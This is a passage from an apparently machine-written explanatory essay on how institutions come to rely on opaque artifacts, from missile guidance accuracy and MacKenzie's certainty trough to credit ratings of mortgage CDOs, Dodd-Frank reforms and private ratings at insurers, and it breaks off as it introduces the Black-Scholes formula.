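# How institutions come to rely on artifacts nobody inside them fully understands

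## What it means to rely on something nobody in the institution understands

Modern institutions rely every day on things that none of their members could fully explain. An airline's pilots can fly an airliner and its mechanics can service one, but none of its employees could go through the flight-control software line by line and say what each part is for. The airline flies the plane anyway, and most people aboard think that is reasonable. Sociologists and philosophers have spent about half a century working out when such reliance is reasonable, and why institutions often go ahead even when it isn't.

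An artifact here means anything made that an institution acts on, such as the airliner, a rating, a pricing model, a computer program, a drug, a mathematical proof or an AI system. Reliance means acting as if the artifact will work, whether or not anyone believes it will. A clerk who suspects a computed total is wrong, but sends out the bill anyway, is relying on the computer. Reliance without belief is common in large organisations because the person who acts on an output is rarely the person who chose the system. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that AI outputs can acquire authority in much the same way, through delegation and organisational rules, even though the system has no human understanding of the role it fills.

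Reliance is justified when good evidence available at the time supports it, whatever the outcome. For example, an airline that buys an aircraft type with a long, clean safety record relies on it justifiably, even if it later loses one to a fault nobody had seen before. If the airline skips its inspections for a year, its reliance is unjustified even if nothing goes wrong.

The evidence also has to be relevant to the job the system will do. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, distinguishes capability (whether a system can do a task at all) from reliability (whether it does the task every time and under varied conditions), and both from moral qualities such as restraint. Wood gives the example of a targeting system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of nearby civilians. An army at war and a peacekeeping force could draw opposite conclusions from the same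 test results about whether to trust it, and both could be right.

### Three sources of opacity

An artifact is opaque when the people relying on it cannot understand how it works. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons machine-learning systems are opaque, and the distinction also applies well to older artifacts.

One reason a system can be opaque is secrecy. A company or a government knows how the system works but withholds the explanation, perhaps to keep competitors away, or perhaps because people would game the system if they knew the rules, as with spam filters. Another reason is lack of skill. The explanation is available, but understanding it takes training that most people don't have. Published source code is opaque to nearly everyone for this reason. The last reason is complexity. Even an expert who can read the code cannot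 say why such a system gave a particular output.

Burrell illustrated complexity with a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how to tell an 8 from a 3 would talk about loops and gaps, but the network's internal units do not correspond to these or to any other parts a person would naturally name. Training adjusted the units jointly until the error rate fell, and it did not require the result to break down into the kind of steps people reason with.

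The three sources of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure to an auditor helps with secrecy, and hiring or training helps with lack of skill. Neither helps much with complexity, where an institution can either use a simpler artifact or find a reason to rely on the complicated one that doesn't depend on understanding how it works. Many artifacts are opaque in more than one way, so an institution may gain very little from ending secrecy alone.

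People tend to blur the difference between an artifact that no single person understands and one that no group understands. Nobody understands a whole airliner, but engineers from the manufacturer and its suppliers could in principle meet and work out why it did a particular thing, because for each part, somebody among them knows how it works and somebody knows how it connects to the next. With a large neural network, even a meeting of everyone who built it may not produce an answer. They can describe the training procedure exactly, and can often explain pieces of what the network does, without being able to say why it produced this output rather than another. An institution can also be in between, when the group that understands the artifact works for somebody else and has no duty to answer the institution's questions.

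### Why dependence is normal

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that acting on what one doesn't understand is not always a lapse. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported a measurement of the lifetime of certain subatomic particles. No author could have done the whole experiment, and some could not have followed the work of specialists in other parts of it. If knowing something requires having the evidence for it oneself, then none of the 99 knew the result of their own paper.

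Hardwig's argument, in rough outline, starts with Anne, who has good reason to think that Bob has good reasons for some claim. Anne doesn't have Bob's reasons, and might not understand them if he explained them. To check them properly, she would have to become an expert in Bob's field and then in the fields he depends on, and there isn't time. Either Anne can rationally believe the claim without having the evidence, or nearly everything educated people believe is irrational. Hardwig took the first option, and added that someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would often end up with worse beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

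The natural reply is that Anne does have evidence, but it is evidence about Bob. Hardwig accepted something close to this in a later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991). On this view, Anne needs Bob to be competent, honest, and realistic about the limits of his own knowledge. These are demanding requirements, and Anne can usually check whether Bob meets them only by asking other people.

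The argument defends relying on Bob because Bob has the reasons, so it doesn't cover an institution's reliance on an artifact that no group of people understands. Anne can follow the chain of experts to its end and find someone who knows that the artifact has worked, but nobody who knows why. Relying on it may still be justified, but the justification then has to come entirely from evidence that it works.

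In *Trust* (1968), the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust in people from trust in systems, using money as his model case. Somebody who accepts a banknote has no view about the character of the central bank's governor. They expect the note to work because it has always worked and because everyone else expects the same. Luhmann thought this kind of trust was easier to learn than personal trust and harder to control. A few bad experiences don't destroy it, and ordinary users can't inspect the system, so trusting it includes trusting that its internal controls work.

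In a later essay Luhmann also distinguished trust from confidence. People trust when they see an alternative and take the risk anyway, and they are confident when no alternative occurs to them. Much reliance inside institutions looks like confidence. For example, a new employee uses the accounting system without considering whether to.

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) write in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, summarising work on trust in use, that people trust an AI system together with the institutions, professionals and accountability mechanisms around it, not the system alone. This arrangement includes workers who interpret the system's outputs, contest them or quietly compensate for their errors. If people trust the whole arrangement, a survey showing that patients trust a hospital's software is mostly evidence that they trust the hospital.

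### Where impersonal trust comes from

In *Production of Trust* (1986), the sociologist Lynne Zucker identified three sources of trust. Process-based trust comes from a record of past dealings. Characteristic-based trust comes from personal traits such as family, ethnicity or a shared background. Institution-based trust comes from formal structures such as professional licences, regulators, insurance and escrow accounts, which let people deal with each other without shared history or kinship.

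Zucker drew on evidence from the United States between 1840 and 1920, when mass immigration, internal migration and frequent business failures led many people to trade with strangers whose backgrounds they could not place. The first two kinds of trust were not enough for this trade, and Zucker argued that credentials, regulation and financial intermediaries developed to fill the gap. The three kinds of trust have rough counterparts for artifacts: a record of earlier use, the maker's standing, and a certificate.

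Certificates raise another problem, which Susan Shapiro described in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987). People who depend on distant agents can't watch them, so societies appoint guardians such as auditors, licensing boards, inspectors and insurers. But the guardians are distant agents too. They know things their clients don't, have their own interests, and are no easier to watch than the original agents. Appointing someone to guard the guardians repeats the problem one level up. Shapiro noted the irony that societies usually respond to failures of trust by placing more trust in somebody else. Dishonest agents can also imitate the visible signs of guardianship, such as seals, audit opinions and official-looking procedures.

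Guardians are still useful, but a certificate is only about as good as the guardian's ability to examine the artifact and reasons for wanting to be right. A guardian who depends on the maker's data is less able to examine the artifact, and one who takes the maker's fee has less reason to be right. The regress stops most convincingly where everyone can see whether the artifact works, as with aircraft, because crashes are public.

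### Adoption without evidence

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan questioned the assumption made so far, that institutions want evidence that an artifact works but face obstacles in getting it. They argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. A planning department or an evaluation system brings legitimacy, and legitimacy brings funding and protection from criticism, whether or not the work improves. When a structure would get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps it for show and does the work separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Inspections then become ceremonial, because a thorough one would expose the gap between the structure and the work, and members rely on a shared assumption that everyone is acting in good faith.

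In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow so alike, and described three pressures. Governments and powerful partners impose some practices. Professionals with the same training carry others from job to job. Uncertain organisations copy those that seem successful. DiMaggio and Powell expected copying to be strongest where organisations poorly understand their own technologies, as they do when they rely on an opaque artifact.

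Both papers are mainly theoretical, but a study Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published in the same year supports them. It examined how American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. Cities' characteristics predicted which ones adopted early, but predicted adoption less and less as the reform spread. This is what one would expect if later cities adopted it because a respectable city was by then supposed to have it.

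Copying can be sensible. If ten banks have each tested a model and adopted it, the eleventh learns something from their choice. But the eleventh would see the same ten adoptions if only the first bank had tested the model and the other nine had copied it, and the banks themselves may not know which happened. Amugongo and colleagues report the ceremonial pattern in AI as well, where organisations can claim legitimacy from ethical principles without changing their practices, which critics call "ethics washing".

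### The missile study and the certainty trough

If evidence often plays a small part in adoption, people who hold the evidence may feel quite differently about an artifact from those who rely on it. The best-known study of this difference is *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990), a history of the guidance systems in American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, drew on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, military officers and defence officials, including the former defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger.

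Long-range missiles of the period steered mainly by inertial guidance. Gyroscopes and accelerometers measured a missile's rotation and acceleration, and a computer used those measurements to work out its position without outside signals. Engineers called such a unit a black box. Sociologists have since adapted the phrase into the term black-boxing, which means treating an artifact as a unit with inputs and outputs, so that people stop asking how it works. For military planners, the output of this box was a number for accuracy. A missile that lands within a mile or so of its aim point can destroy a city, but destroying an enemy missile in a hardened silo takes far greater accuracy, so which nuclear strategies looked possible depended partly on that number.

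The number was also hard to check. The United States only once fired a nuclear-armed strategic missile and detonated its warhead, in a 1962 test called Frigate Bird, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ruled out repeating it. Later tests used unarmed missiles, many flown from California to Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. In a war, large numbers of missiles would have launched from operational silos and flown north over the Arctic, through a slightly different gravitational field. *Inventing Accuracy* shows that estimating wartime accuracy from the tests took models, assumptions and judgement about which test results to count and how.

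Analysts expressed accuracy as circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of a circle that would contain half of the warheads. Suppose that a warhead destroys its target if it lands within a distance R, and that the shots scatter evenly around the target. The chance of success is then 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²), or about 94 percent if R is twice the CEP. If the shots cluster just as tightly around a point a distance R from the target, the chance falls to about 41 percent. Specialists called this kind of displacement "bias." An article in The New York Review of Books, based on interviews with scientists and former officials, argued that because of bias nobody could count on achieving the accuracies assumed in the strategic debate. It added that the problem had led a "semi-secret existence" for a decade, since the test data were among the government's most closely held secrets.

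MacKenzie found that the engineers and analysts who produced the missile figures were fairly cautious about them, because they knew how much judgement had gone into them. The most certain were people committed to the missile programmes who used the figures without producing them. The least certain stood outside those programmes or favoured a rival technology. Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate in 1964, wanted more spending on bombers and made the missiles' doubtful performance a campaign issue. The Air Force general Curtis LeMay was also sceptical. Uncertainty is therefore fairly high among those closest to the making of the knowledge, dips among the users and managers further away, and rises again among the opponents furthest from it. MacKenzie called the dip the certainty trough.

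Makers are less certain than users because they see unresolved problems, most of which are no longer visible by the time the result reaches anyone else. The sociologist Harry Collins had already described this effect in science as "distance lends enchantment". Opponents' doubts have more to do with allegiance. They don't trust the institution that vouches for the figures, and they have a motive to look for weaknesses.

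That mixture of causes is the idea's main weakness. A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objected that the horizontal axis changes from closeness to the work at one end to political position at the other, so the simple curve misleads. This seems right. The mixture also makes opponents' doubts hard to interpret, since people in Goldwater's position would have had reason to doubt the missiles however accurate they were.

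Later work supports the pattern only in part. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) cited several studies that point to it, but presented the curve as a schematic drawing. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) reported that nuclear warhead designers were uncertain too, and stressed how much their knowledge depended on human judgement, even for well-established bomb designs. MacKenzie allowed that they may have had particular reasons for saying so. One possible reason is that stressing judgement also helps make the case for keeping designers employed.

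The most serious challenge to the trough came from Myanna Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. Makers and users were hard to tell apart, because several sites contribute to a climate model and many people do both jobs. Some users were also better than the modellers at spotting a model's shortcomings. If that holds generally, the left side of the curve is unreliable, and makers' confidence doesn't settle much, though their doubts are still a strong warning. The middle of the trough holds up best. Managers who receive a clean number tend to be surer of it than the way it was produced warrants.

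Nobody knows who was right about the missiles, because nobody has fired them in a war. Even wartime use may not settle such a dispute. In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot missiles were launched against Iraqi Scuds on live television, and the Patriot's defenders and critics drew opposite conclusions from the same events. The Patriot clearly failed on 25 February, when a battery at Dhahran did not fire at a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. Investigators traced the likely cause to an error of 0.0001 percent in how the radar software represented time. The corrected software arrived a day later. MacKenzie concluded from several kinds of accidents that believing a computer system is safe can make it dangerous, because people stop taking precautions, and that a healthy fear of it helps keep it safe.

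### Eight grounds for reliance

An institution that cannot explain an artifact still needs something to say when a board, a judge or a customer asks why it acted on the thing. A ground for reliance is what it points to in place of understanding. Eight of them recur, usually in combination:

- Past performance: the artifact, or others like it, has worked so far in ordinary use.
- Outcome tests: somebody has compared what the artifact said or did with what then happened, without examining how it works.
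- Third-party certification: a body separate from both the maker and the user has examined the artifact, or the maker's process, and approved it.
- Vouching for the makers: the institution trusts the people or the firm behind the artifact because of their reputation, credentials or character.
- A legal or regulatory rule: a legislature, court or regulator requires the institution to use the artifact, or permits it to treat the output as correct.
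- Imitation of peers: comparable institutions already rely on the artifact.
- A human check: a person reviews the output and has the power to reject it before it takes effect.
- A mechanical check: a second device or program, simpler than the artifact or independent of it, verifies the output or limits what the artifact can do.

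## Credit ratings of mortgage securities

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three firms, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most of the world's ratings. Their scales run from AAA, which investors treat as nearly riskless, down through AA, A and BBB to the "speculative" or junk grades. By the early 2000s, legislatures and regulators had written these third-party ratings into laws and regulations.

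Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, banks, insurers and pension funds relied on credit ratings to buy mortgage securities that few of them could have analysed themselves. The sociologist MacKenzie, who described the certainty trough, also studied how these ratings were produced. His paper *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (2011) draws on 87 interviews with 77 people in the market, including bankers, modellers and 16 current or former employees of rating agencies. Twenty-nine of the interviews took place before the crisis, which is valuable because people tend to remember after a disaster that they were more doubtful than they actually were.

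### From home loans to ABS CDOs

A mortgage-backed security is a claim on the payments from a pool of home loans. A bank sets up a separate company, which buys several thousand mortgages and raises the money by selling securities to investors. As the homeowners pay, the company passes their payments on to the investors.

Modern mortgage securities began in the United States in 1970 as a government programme. The government guaranteed investors against default, so they worried mainly about homeowners repaying early when interest rates fell. From 1977 banks also issued securities without a guarantee. The rating agencies took on the job of judging the risk of default, while most investors still focused on early repayment. As late as 2007, a textbook noted that buyers of the senior securities "typically assume that principal will be returned with 100% certainty".

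The issuer divides the claims on the pool's payments into tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses. The next, called mezzanine, loses money only after the lowest has lost everything, and the senior tranches lose last. A typical security built from subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit histories) was 81 percent AAA, 11 percent AA, 4 percent A and 3 percent BBB, with a small, even riskier portion at the bottom. S&P gave a tranche AAA only if it could survive defaults on the scale of the Great Depression. That might mean 10 percent of the loans defaulting in a pool of ordinary mortgages, and 40 percent in a risky subprime pool.

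A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, has the same structure, but its pool originally held corporate bonds and loans. Around 1999 bankers began to fill CDOs with tranches of mortgage securities instead. The market called these ABS CDOs, because mortgage securities are a kind of asset-backed security (ABS). Mezzanine ABS CDOs bought mostly BBB tranches, and the agencies typically rated about three-quarters of each CDO AAA.

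### Correlation

Whether three-quarters of a pool of BBB assets deserves an AAA rating depends on how likely the assets are to fail together. Suppose a pool holds 100 loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and a tranche loses money only if more than ten of them default. If the loans default independently of one another, the tranche has about a 1.1 percent chance of losing money.

Defaults aren't independent, because a recession or a fall in house prices hurts many borrowers at once. The standard way to allow for this was the one-factor Gaussian copula. It gives each borrower a score:

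Z = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · ε

M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and ε is the borrower's own luck. Both are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve). The correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the shared part counts. A borrower whose overall chance of default is p defaults if Z falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a given economy M, each borrower's chance of default is therefore:

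p(M) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · M) / √(1 − ρ) )

In a very large pool individual luck averages out, so the share of loans that default is almost exactly p(M). The chance that this share exceeds some level x is then:

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ )

In a Gaussian copula model of a large pool of loans, if each loan has a 5 percent chance of defaulting and the correlation between loans is 0.2, the probability that more than 10 percent of them default is about 13 percent. The correlation doesn't change the average number of defaults, but it makes loans more likely to default together.

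Senior tranches are especially sensitive to the correlation between the loans. For the same loans, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the chance that more than half the pool defaults from about 0.13 percent to about 3.3 percent. An investor who wanted a nearly riskless security might accept the lower risk but not the higher one.

Nobody could observe the correlation ρ directly. Bank traders used the same model for pricing and hedging, and for companies they often used the correlation between share prices instead. In a 2008 essay for the London Review of Books, MacKenzie reported that even before the crisis no insider would express complete confidence in the model. People used it anyway, partly because it gave different institutions a common language.

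### Why buyers didn't look inside

Some buyers understood these models well, but the market would have been small if everyone had needed to. Ratings let buyers ignore the detail. They could compare two securities with the same grade, however different their contents, and choose the one with the higher spread, which is the extra interest paid over a benchmark rate. A dealer recalled knowing that a deal was sold "if you hit a certain spread for a given rating." Issuers therefore designed securities around the agencies' published methods.

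Buyers also had little choice about using ratings. MacKenzie cites a survey in which 74 percent of American fund managers and 78 percent of European ones could not buy anything rated below a required minimum. According to the same survey, more than 100 federal laws and 50 regulations in the United States incorporated ratings. Bank regulators let banks hold much less capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) against highly rated securities, so a bank benefited from a AAA rating even if nobody there believed it.

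Checking the rating was also expensive. *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014) calculates how much income a buyer had to pay for analysis. For each of three real securities, it assumes that the buyer invested $100 million of borrowed money in the best-paying AAA tranche. The investment in the mortgage security earned $240,000 a year after borrowing costs, or $53.25 for each of the security's 4,507 mortgages. The CDO investment earned more, but the CDO was backed by about 352,000 mortgages, which left $1.14 for each. A CDO built from other CDOs was backed by nearly 20 million mortgages, which left seven cents for each.

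Buyers were also short of time. Serious buyers used a program called Intex, which works out how a given rate of mortgage defaults would affect each tranche. One run took minutes for a plain mortgage security and hours for a CDO. Good risk estimates would have needed a million runs, but most people did a handful. Hardie and MacKenzie argue that the agencies could not solve this problem for the buyers because the agencies weren't paid enough for the work either. In 2006 Moody's was rating more than two new CDOs every business day.

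### Two departments and one risk

The agencies rated ABS CDOs in two stages, and MacKenzie thinks this was the decisive mistake. First, the department that handled mortgage securities rated their tranches. Then the department that handled CDOs took those ratings as given and rated the CDO much as if its pool held corporate bonds. This matched how the agencies already divided their work and let them reuse their software.

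The second department needed a figure for the correlation between mortgage tranches, but these had rarely defaulted, so there was little data to estimate it from. For tranches backed by the same kind of lending, S&P settled on 0.3, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry. It had chosen that figure in 2001 partly because it reproduced the ratings from an older and cruder method. Moody's used a similar figure. One interviewee told MacKenzie that a correlation of 0.5 would have made mezzanine ABS CDOs unprofitable to build.

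The agencies counted diversification twice. A company can fail for reasons of its own, so pooling many companies' bonds removes a lot of risk. But a mortgage tranche already rests on thousands of loans from all over the country, so most of the local and personal bad luck has been averaged out. The remaining risk is mainly that of a national downturn, which pooling the tranches cannot remove. In the formula above, if two large pools hold similar loans and share the same M, the same fraction of each will default, so any economy bad enough to wipe out the BBB tranche of one will also wipe out the BBB tranche of the other.

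Real pools were nearly that similar. In *Safer than Safe*, MacKenzie's review of Gillian Tett's book on the crisis, a former auditor describes accidentally checking one security's summary tables against another's loan data and finding that they agreed almost completely.

Around 2006, a few CDO specialists at one agency modelled the underlying mortgages out of curiosity and found a correlation of about 0.8 between tranches. They never wrote it up, because ABS CDOs weren't their responsibility and their method was simple.

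By comparison, one department handled every layer of CDOs made from slices of corporate CDOs. Its analysts put the underlying companies into a single pool and modelled that, so they counted diversification only once. These products were less profitable, and the market for them stayed much smaller.

The two-stage method created a gap between the ratings of ABS CDOs and their risk, which banks could profit from. A bank could buy BBB tranches that paid high interest, package them, sell most of the package as AAA at lower interest, and keep much of the difference. Banks issued $307.7 billion of ABS CDOs in 2006.

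### The doubters

Some investors had once checked the mortgages carefully. Buyers of the BBB tranches would be among the first to lose money if borrowers defaulted, so they asked for the electronic records of individual loans, took up to a week to study them, and sometimes refused to buy until the issuer changed the pool. These tranches were hard to sell, and issuers often tried to sell them first, knowing that the AAA tranches would go, in one interviewee's words, "to people who don't want to think". AAA buyers were therefore depending, knowingly or not, on the BBB buyers' scrutiny as well as the agencies'.

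ABS CDOs pushed these investors out. CDO managers would accept less interest for the same risk because they planned to pass it on, and by 2005–2006 CDOs were buying about 90 percent of newly issued BBB tranches. Some managers still tried to be selective, and one avoided securities from the lender Ameriquest because its standards looked low. But a manager with a CDO to fill had to buy something, and the time for analysis shrank to a day or less. MacKenzie suggests that losing these investors as gatekeepers made reckless lending easier, but calls this a plausible hypothesis, since low interest rates and the house-price bubble also contributed.

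Doubts about mortgage CDOs helped protect J.P. Morgan, which had pioneered CDOs of corporate debt. In 1999 a German bank asked it to build one from mortgages and other consumer loans. Some of J.P. Morgan's specialists objected that the assets were "way too correlated". The firm built a very conservative version, did only one more large deal of the kind, and avoided the losses that crippled its rivals.

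In the wider market, investors who doubted mortgage securities ended up helping the boom grow. They could bet against mortgage tranches with credit default swaps, contracts in which one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if the security defaults. Banks built "synthetic" CDOs that took the other side of these bets and used the fees to pay investors, so more bets against subprime mortgages allowed banks to create more CDOs.

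Even investors who were sceptical of mortgage securities often trusted the AAA grade. A trading group at Morgan Stanley correctly bet about $2 billion against BBB mortgage tranches. To cover the fees on that bet, it insured at least $16 billion of AAA tranches of ABS CDOs, which consisted largely of BBB tranches like those it expected to fail. The trade lost $9 billion.

### Predicted and actual defaults

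MacKenzie compares the three-year probability of default assumed in S&P's CDO software in June 2006 with how subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007 had performed by July 2009.

| Original rating | Assumed default rate (%) | Actual default rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| AA | 0.042 | 8.16 |
| A | 0.088 | 29.21 |
| BBB | 0.488 | 56.10 |
| BBB− | 0.881 | 66.67 |

AAA mortgage tranches defaulted twelve times as often as the software assumed. Many had been downgraded, but few had defaulted by then, because the Great Depression test had left them a large cushion against losses. Tranches rated A defaulted more than 300 times as often as the software assumed.

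The ABS CDOs held those middle tranches. If a CDO's assets are poor enough, it enters what its contract calls an event of default, and its senior investors can take control. About 30 percent of ABS CDOs issued in 2005 had an event of default, as did over 80 percent of those issued in 2007. Downgrades also came quickly. Moody's rated the top tranche of one mortgage CDO Aaa in April 2007, and by November had cut it 14 notches to B2, well below investment grade.

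In October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the financial system's losses at $1.4 trillion. Mortgage securities, other asset-backed securities and CDOs accounted for $770 billion of that. The largest category was ABS CDOs, at $290 billion. Banks bore at least half of that loss because they had kept or bought the supposedly safest tranches. Citigroup wrote off $34.1 billion on ABS CDOs, and the insurer AIG lost $33.2 billion on contracts insuring them.

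Relying on the AAA grade of a plain mortgage security was at least defensible. The agencies had tested such securities against a severe historical episode, and the securities had a good record, although mostly from years of rising house prices. Buyers had poor grounds for relying on the rating of an ABS CDO, even on the evidence available in 2006. The case for these ratings rested mostly on the record of mortgage securities and the methods used for corporate CDOs, and hardly anyone had studied the combination. MacKenzie found about a dozen textbooks on modelling correlation in corporate CDOs and none on ABS CDOs.

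### Rival explanations

The most popular explanation is that the issuer pays. The bank selling a security chooses which agency rates it and pays the fee, so an agency that is too strict loses business. The evidence of this pressure is good. Internal emails that a US Senate subcommittee released in 2010 show worries about market share and some doubts about particular ratings. MacKenzie also cites a study finding that the portion of mortgage securities rated below AAA shrank by about a fifth between mid-2005 and mid-2007, after allowing for the quality of the loans.

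But shrinking by a fifth only reduced the cushion beneath the AAA tranches from roughly 24 percent of the security to 19 percent. It is hard to see how that could explain default rates hundreds of times higher than predicted. The correlation of 0.3 could also look cautious to the people who chose it. It dates from 2001, when ABS CDOs held a wide mixture of assets, and one statistical estimate for mortgage pools, based on data from 1995–2002, was only 0.06.

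That points towards honest error. Mortgage defaults had been rare, and the data came from a favourable period. *When AAA Satisfies Nothing* (2026) goes further and asks whether even an agency with no bad incentives could have achieved AAA reliability for such products, which it puts at about 99.9 percent over five years. The evidence conflicts on how innocent the error was. One of Hardie and MacKenzie's interviewees said that market participants widely understood 0.3 to be far too low, but MacKenzie found almost no criticism of it in documents from the time. The documents are probably the better guide, since people can easily come to believe later that they had known. Still, a few curious employees found the problem with a simple model, so an agency that had wanted to find it could have done so.

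MacKenzie's own explanation is organisational. Mortgage specialists knew that lending standards were slipping, and CDO specialists knew that everything depended on correlation, but few people knew both. The same agencies did better with CDOs of corporate CDOs, where one department handled the whole job, which supports this explanation. But this is only one comparison, and that department also had much better data on corporate defaults. MacKenzie interviewed mainly CDO specialists at the agencies, so the account contains little from the mortgage departments' perspective.

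Finally, some buyers knew the ratings were generous and had reasons to accept them. Before the crisis, a rating agency employee told investors that a complicated product a competitor had rated AAA deserved BBB. They agreed but welcomed the AAA because it lowered the capital they had to hold. Some traders insured their CDO tranches with firms that could not have paid out in a real disaster, because the insurance let them book profits immediately. A risk manager said they bought protection "they knew was worthless" but thought they would never need. Even these traders seem to have believed the disaster wouldn't come. Merrill Lynch once refused to sell Morgan Stanley $2 billion of its top ABS CDO tranches over a difference of $800,000 a year in interest, which makes little sense for a bank that saw real danger.

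These explanations are compatible. The mistake arose from separate departments and scarce data, while fees and capital rules explain its scale and why hardly anyone with the power to correct it looked for it. MacKenzie found no clear evidence that the agencies saw the danger of ABS CDOs and ignored it for money. But an agency earned a fee for each rating and nothing for discovering that a whole class of ratings was wrong, so it could keep making the mistake without being dishonest.

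### What the Dodd-Frank Act removed

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried to stop federal rules from relying on credit ratings. It deleted references to ratings from several statutes and ordered every federal agency to replace them in its regulations with another standard of creditworthiness. Bank regulators redefined an investment-grade security as one whose issuer has adequate capacity to meet its commitments, and required banks to judge that capacity themselves. For securitisations, they replaced ratings in the capital rules with a formula based on the tranche's position and the state of the underlying loans. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) removed ratings from its rules for money market funds in 2015.

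Congress left the issuer-pays model in place. It asked the SEC to study a system in which someone other than the issuer would choose the rating agency, but the SEC never set one up.

Events in July 2010 showed how hard it would be to end the market's reliance on ratings. Congress had made it easier to sue rating agencies over ratings quoted in a prospectus, so the agencies refused to let issuers quote them. But SEC rules required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose the ratings they depended on. Public sales of new securities stalled, and within days the SEC told Ford's lending arm that it could leave the ratings out. Investors kept using the ratings even though they no longer appeared in the prospectus.

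Much of the reliance on ratings comes from contracts rather than federal law, and the Act didn't change those contracts. Pension funds write minimum ratings into their agreements with managers, and lenders write them into collateral agreements. The Act also didn't reduce the cost of analysis, so a buyer earning a few cents per mortgage still needs somebody else's opinion.

### Private ratings in insurers' portfolios

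The Act's order also applied only to federal agencies, but in the United States the states regulate insurance. They coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose formulas set how much capital an insurer should hold. For most corporate bonds, the formulas still set the capital charge mechanically from the credit rating.

Since the crisis, life insurers have moved heavily into private credit, loans that borrowers negotiate directly with investors instead of selling on public markets. NAIC's *Private Credit* (2026) cites an estimate of $1.8 trillion for the whole market in 2023. Many of these assets carry a private letter rating, which the rating agency gives only to the issuer and a few investors, so outsiders can't compare the grade with the security and complain, as they can with a public rating. A study by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi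 of Columbia Business School found that US life insurers' privately rated holdings have grown from $46 billion to $481 billion, or from 1.5 to 12 percent of their bonds, according to Institutional Investor.

A reform meant to make insurers safer probably sped this up. Before 2021, AAA and A− bonds both carried a capital charge of 0.39 percent, so insurers had an incentive to buy the riskiest bonds at each level of charge. The NAIC then introduced twenty finer categories, with charges of 0.16 percent for AAA and 1.02 percent for A−. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the insurers whose charges would rise most under the new schedule shifted towards privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital. Among bonds from the same company in the same quarter, those with private ratings carried capital charges about 1.9 percentage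 points lower than those with public ratings. Privately rated bonds also paid nearly one percentage point more interest than publicly rated bonds of the same grade, which suggests that buyers knew they were riskier. Correcting for the generous grades removed about half of the reform's apparent improvement in safety.

That study mostly compares ratings with other ratings and with prices, but the Columbia researchers also tested outcomes. According to The Royal Gazette, they found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated debt with the same grade. KBRA, one of the smaller agencies in this market, challenged the study's methods in *Private Credit* (2026). KBRA has an obvious interest in the answer, but its paper also reports the study's finding that agencies downgraded privately rated bonds less often. If both findings hold, agencies rate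 private assets too high at the start and then fail to downgrade them when they go bad.

The NAIC had raised similar concerns. In 2024 it published a study comparing private ratings with its own scores. Smaller agencies' ratings averaged about three notches higher and larger agencies' about two, according to press coverage attached to a consultation response to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. The NAIC withdrew the study in May 2025, amid a dispute among the rating agencies. It had also voted in August 2024 to let its staff challenge ratings they consider unreasonable. That power was due to start in January 2026, but KBRA reports a delay. Insurers must now file a report explaining each private rating, and the NAIC's rules require the report to "possess analytical substance".

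It is unclear how much danger this poses to policyholders. ICLE, an American policy research centre, estimates in *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency* that private credit made up about 6 percent of life insurers' $9.9 trillion in assets in 2025, a share it calls "material, but modest". Many privately rated bonds are also ordinary loans to companies, without the double layer of tranches that ruined ABS CDOs. But some insurers do hold layered products. One example is the rated note feeder, a vehicle that invests in a private-credit fund and issues rated notes against its stake, so that the insurer can treat much of the investment as a bond. Rosanes (2026), in *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*, reported Moody's warning that these structures reduce the capital insurers must hold but carry untested credit risk. Later in October 2026, St. Clair (2026),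 in *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*, reported that life insurers were resisting a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities.

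## Pricing and risk models inside banks

Most buyers of rated securities never examined the models behind the ratings. Inside investment banks, however, many of the people who relied on pricing models were quantitative analysts, or quants, who had helped build the models and knew their faults. Many quants kept using models they thought were wrong. The history of two such models, one for options and one for pools of corporate debt, shows fairly clearly why.

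### The Black-Scholes formula

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, on a later date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost, which Robert C. Merton derived in a different way:

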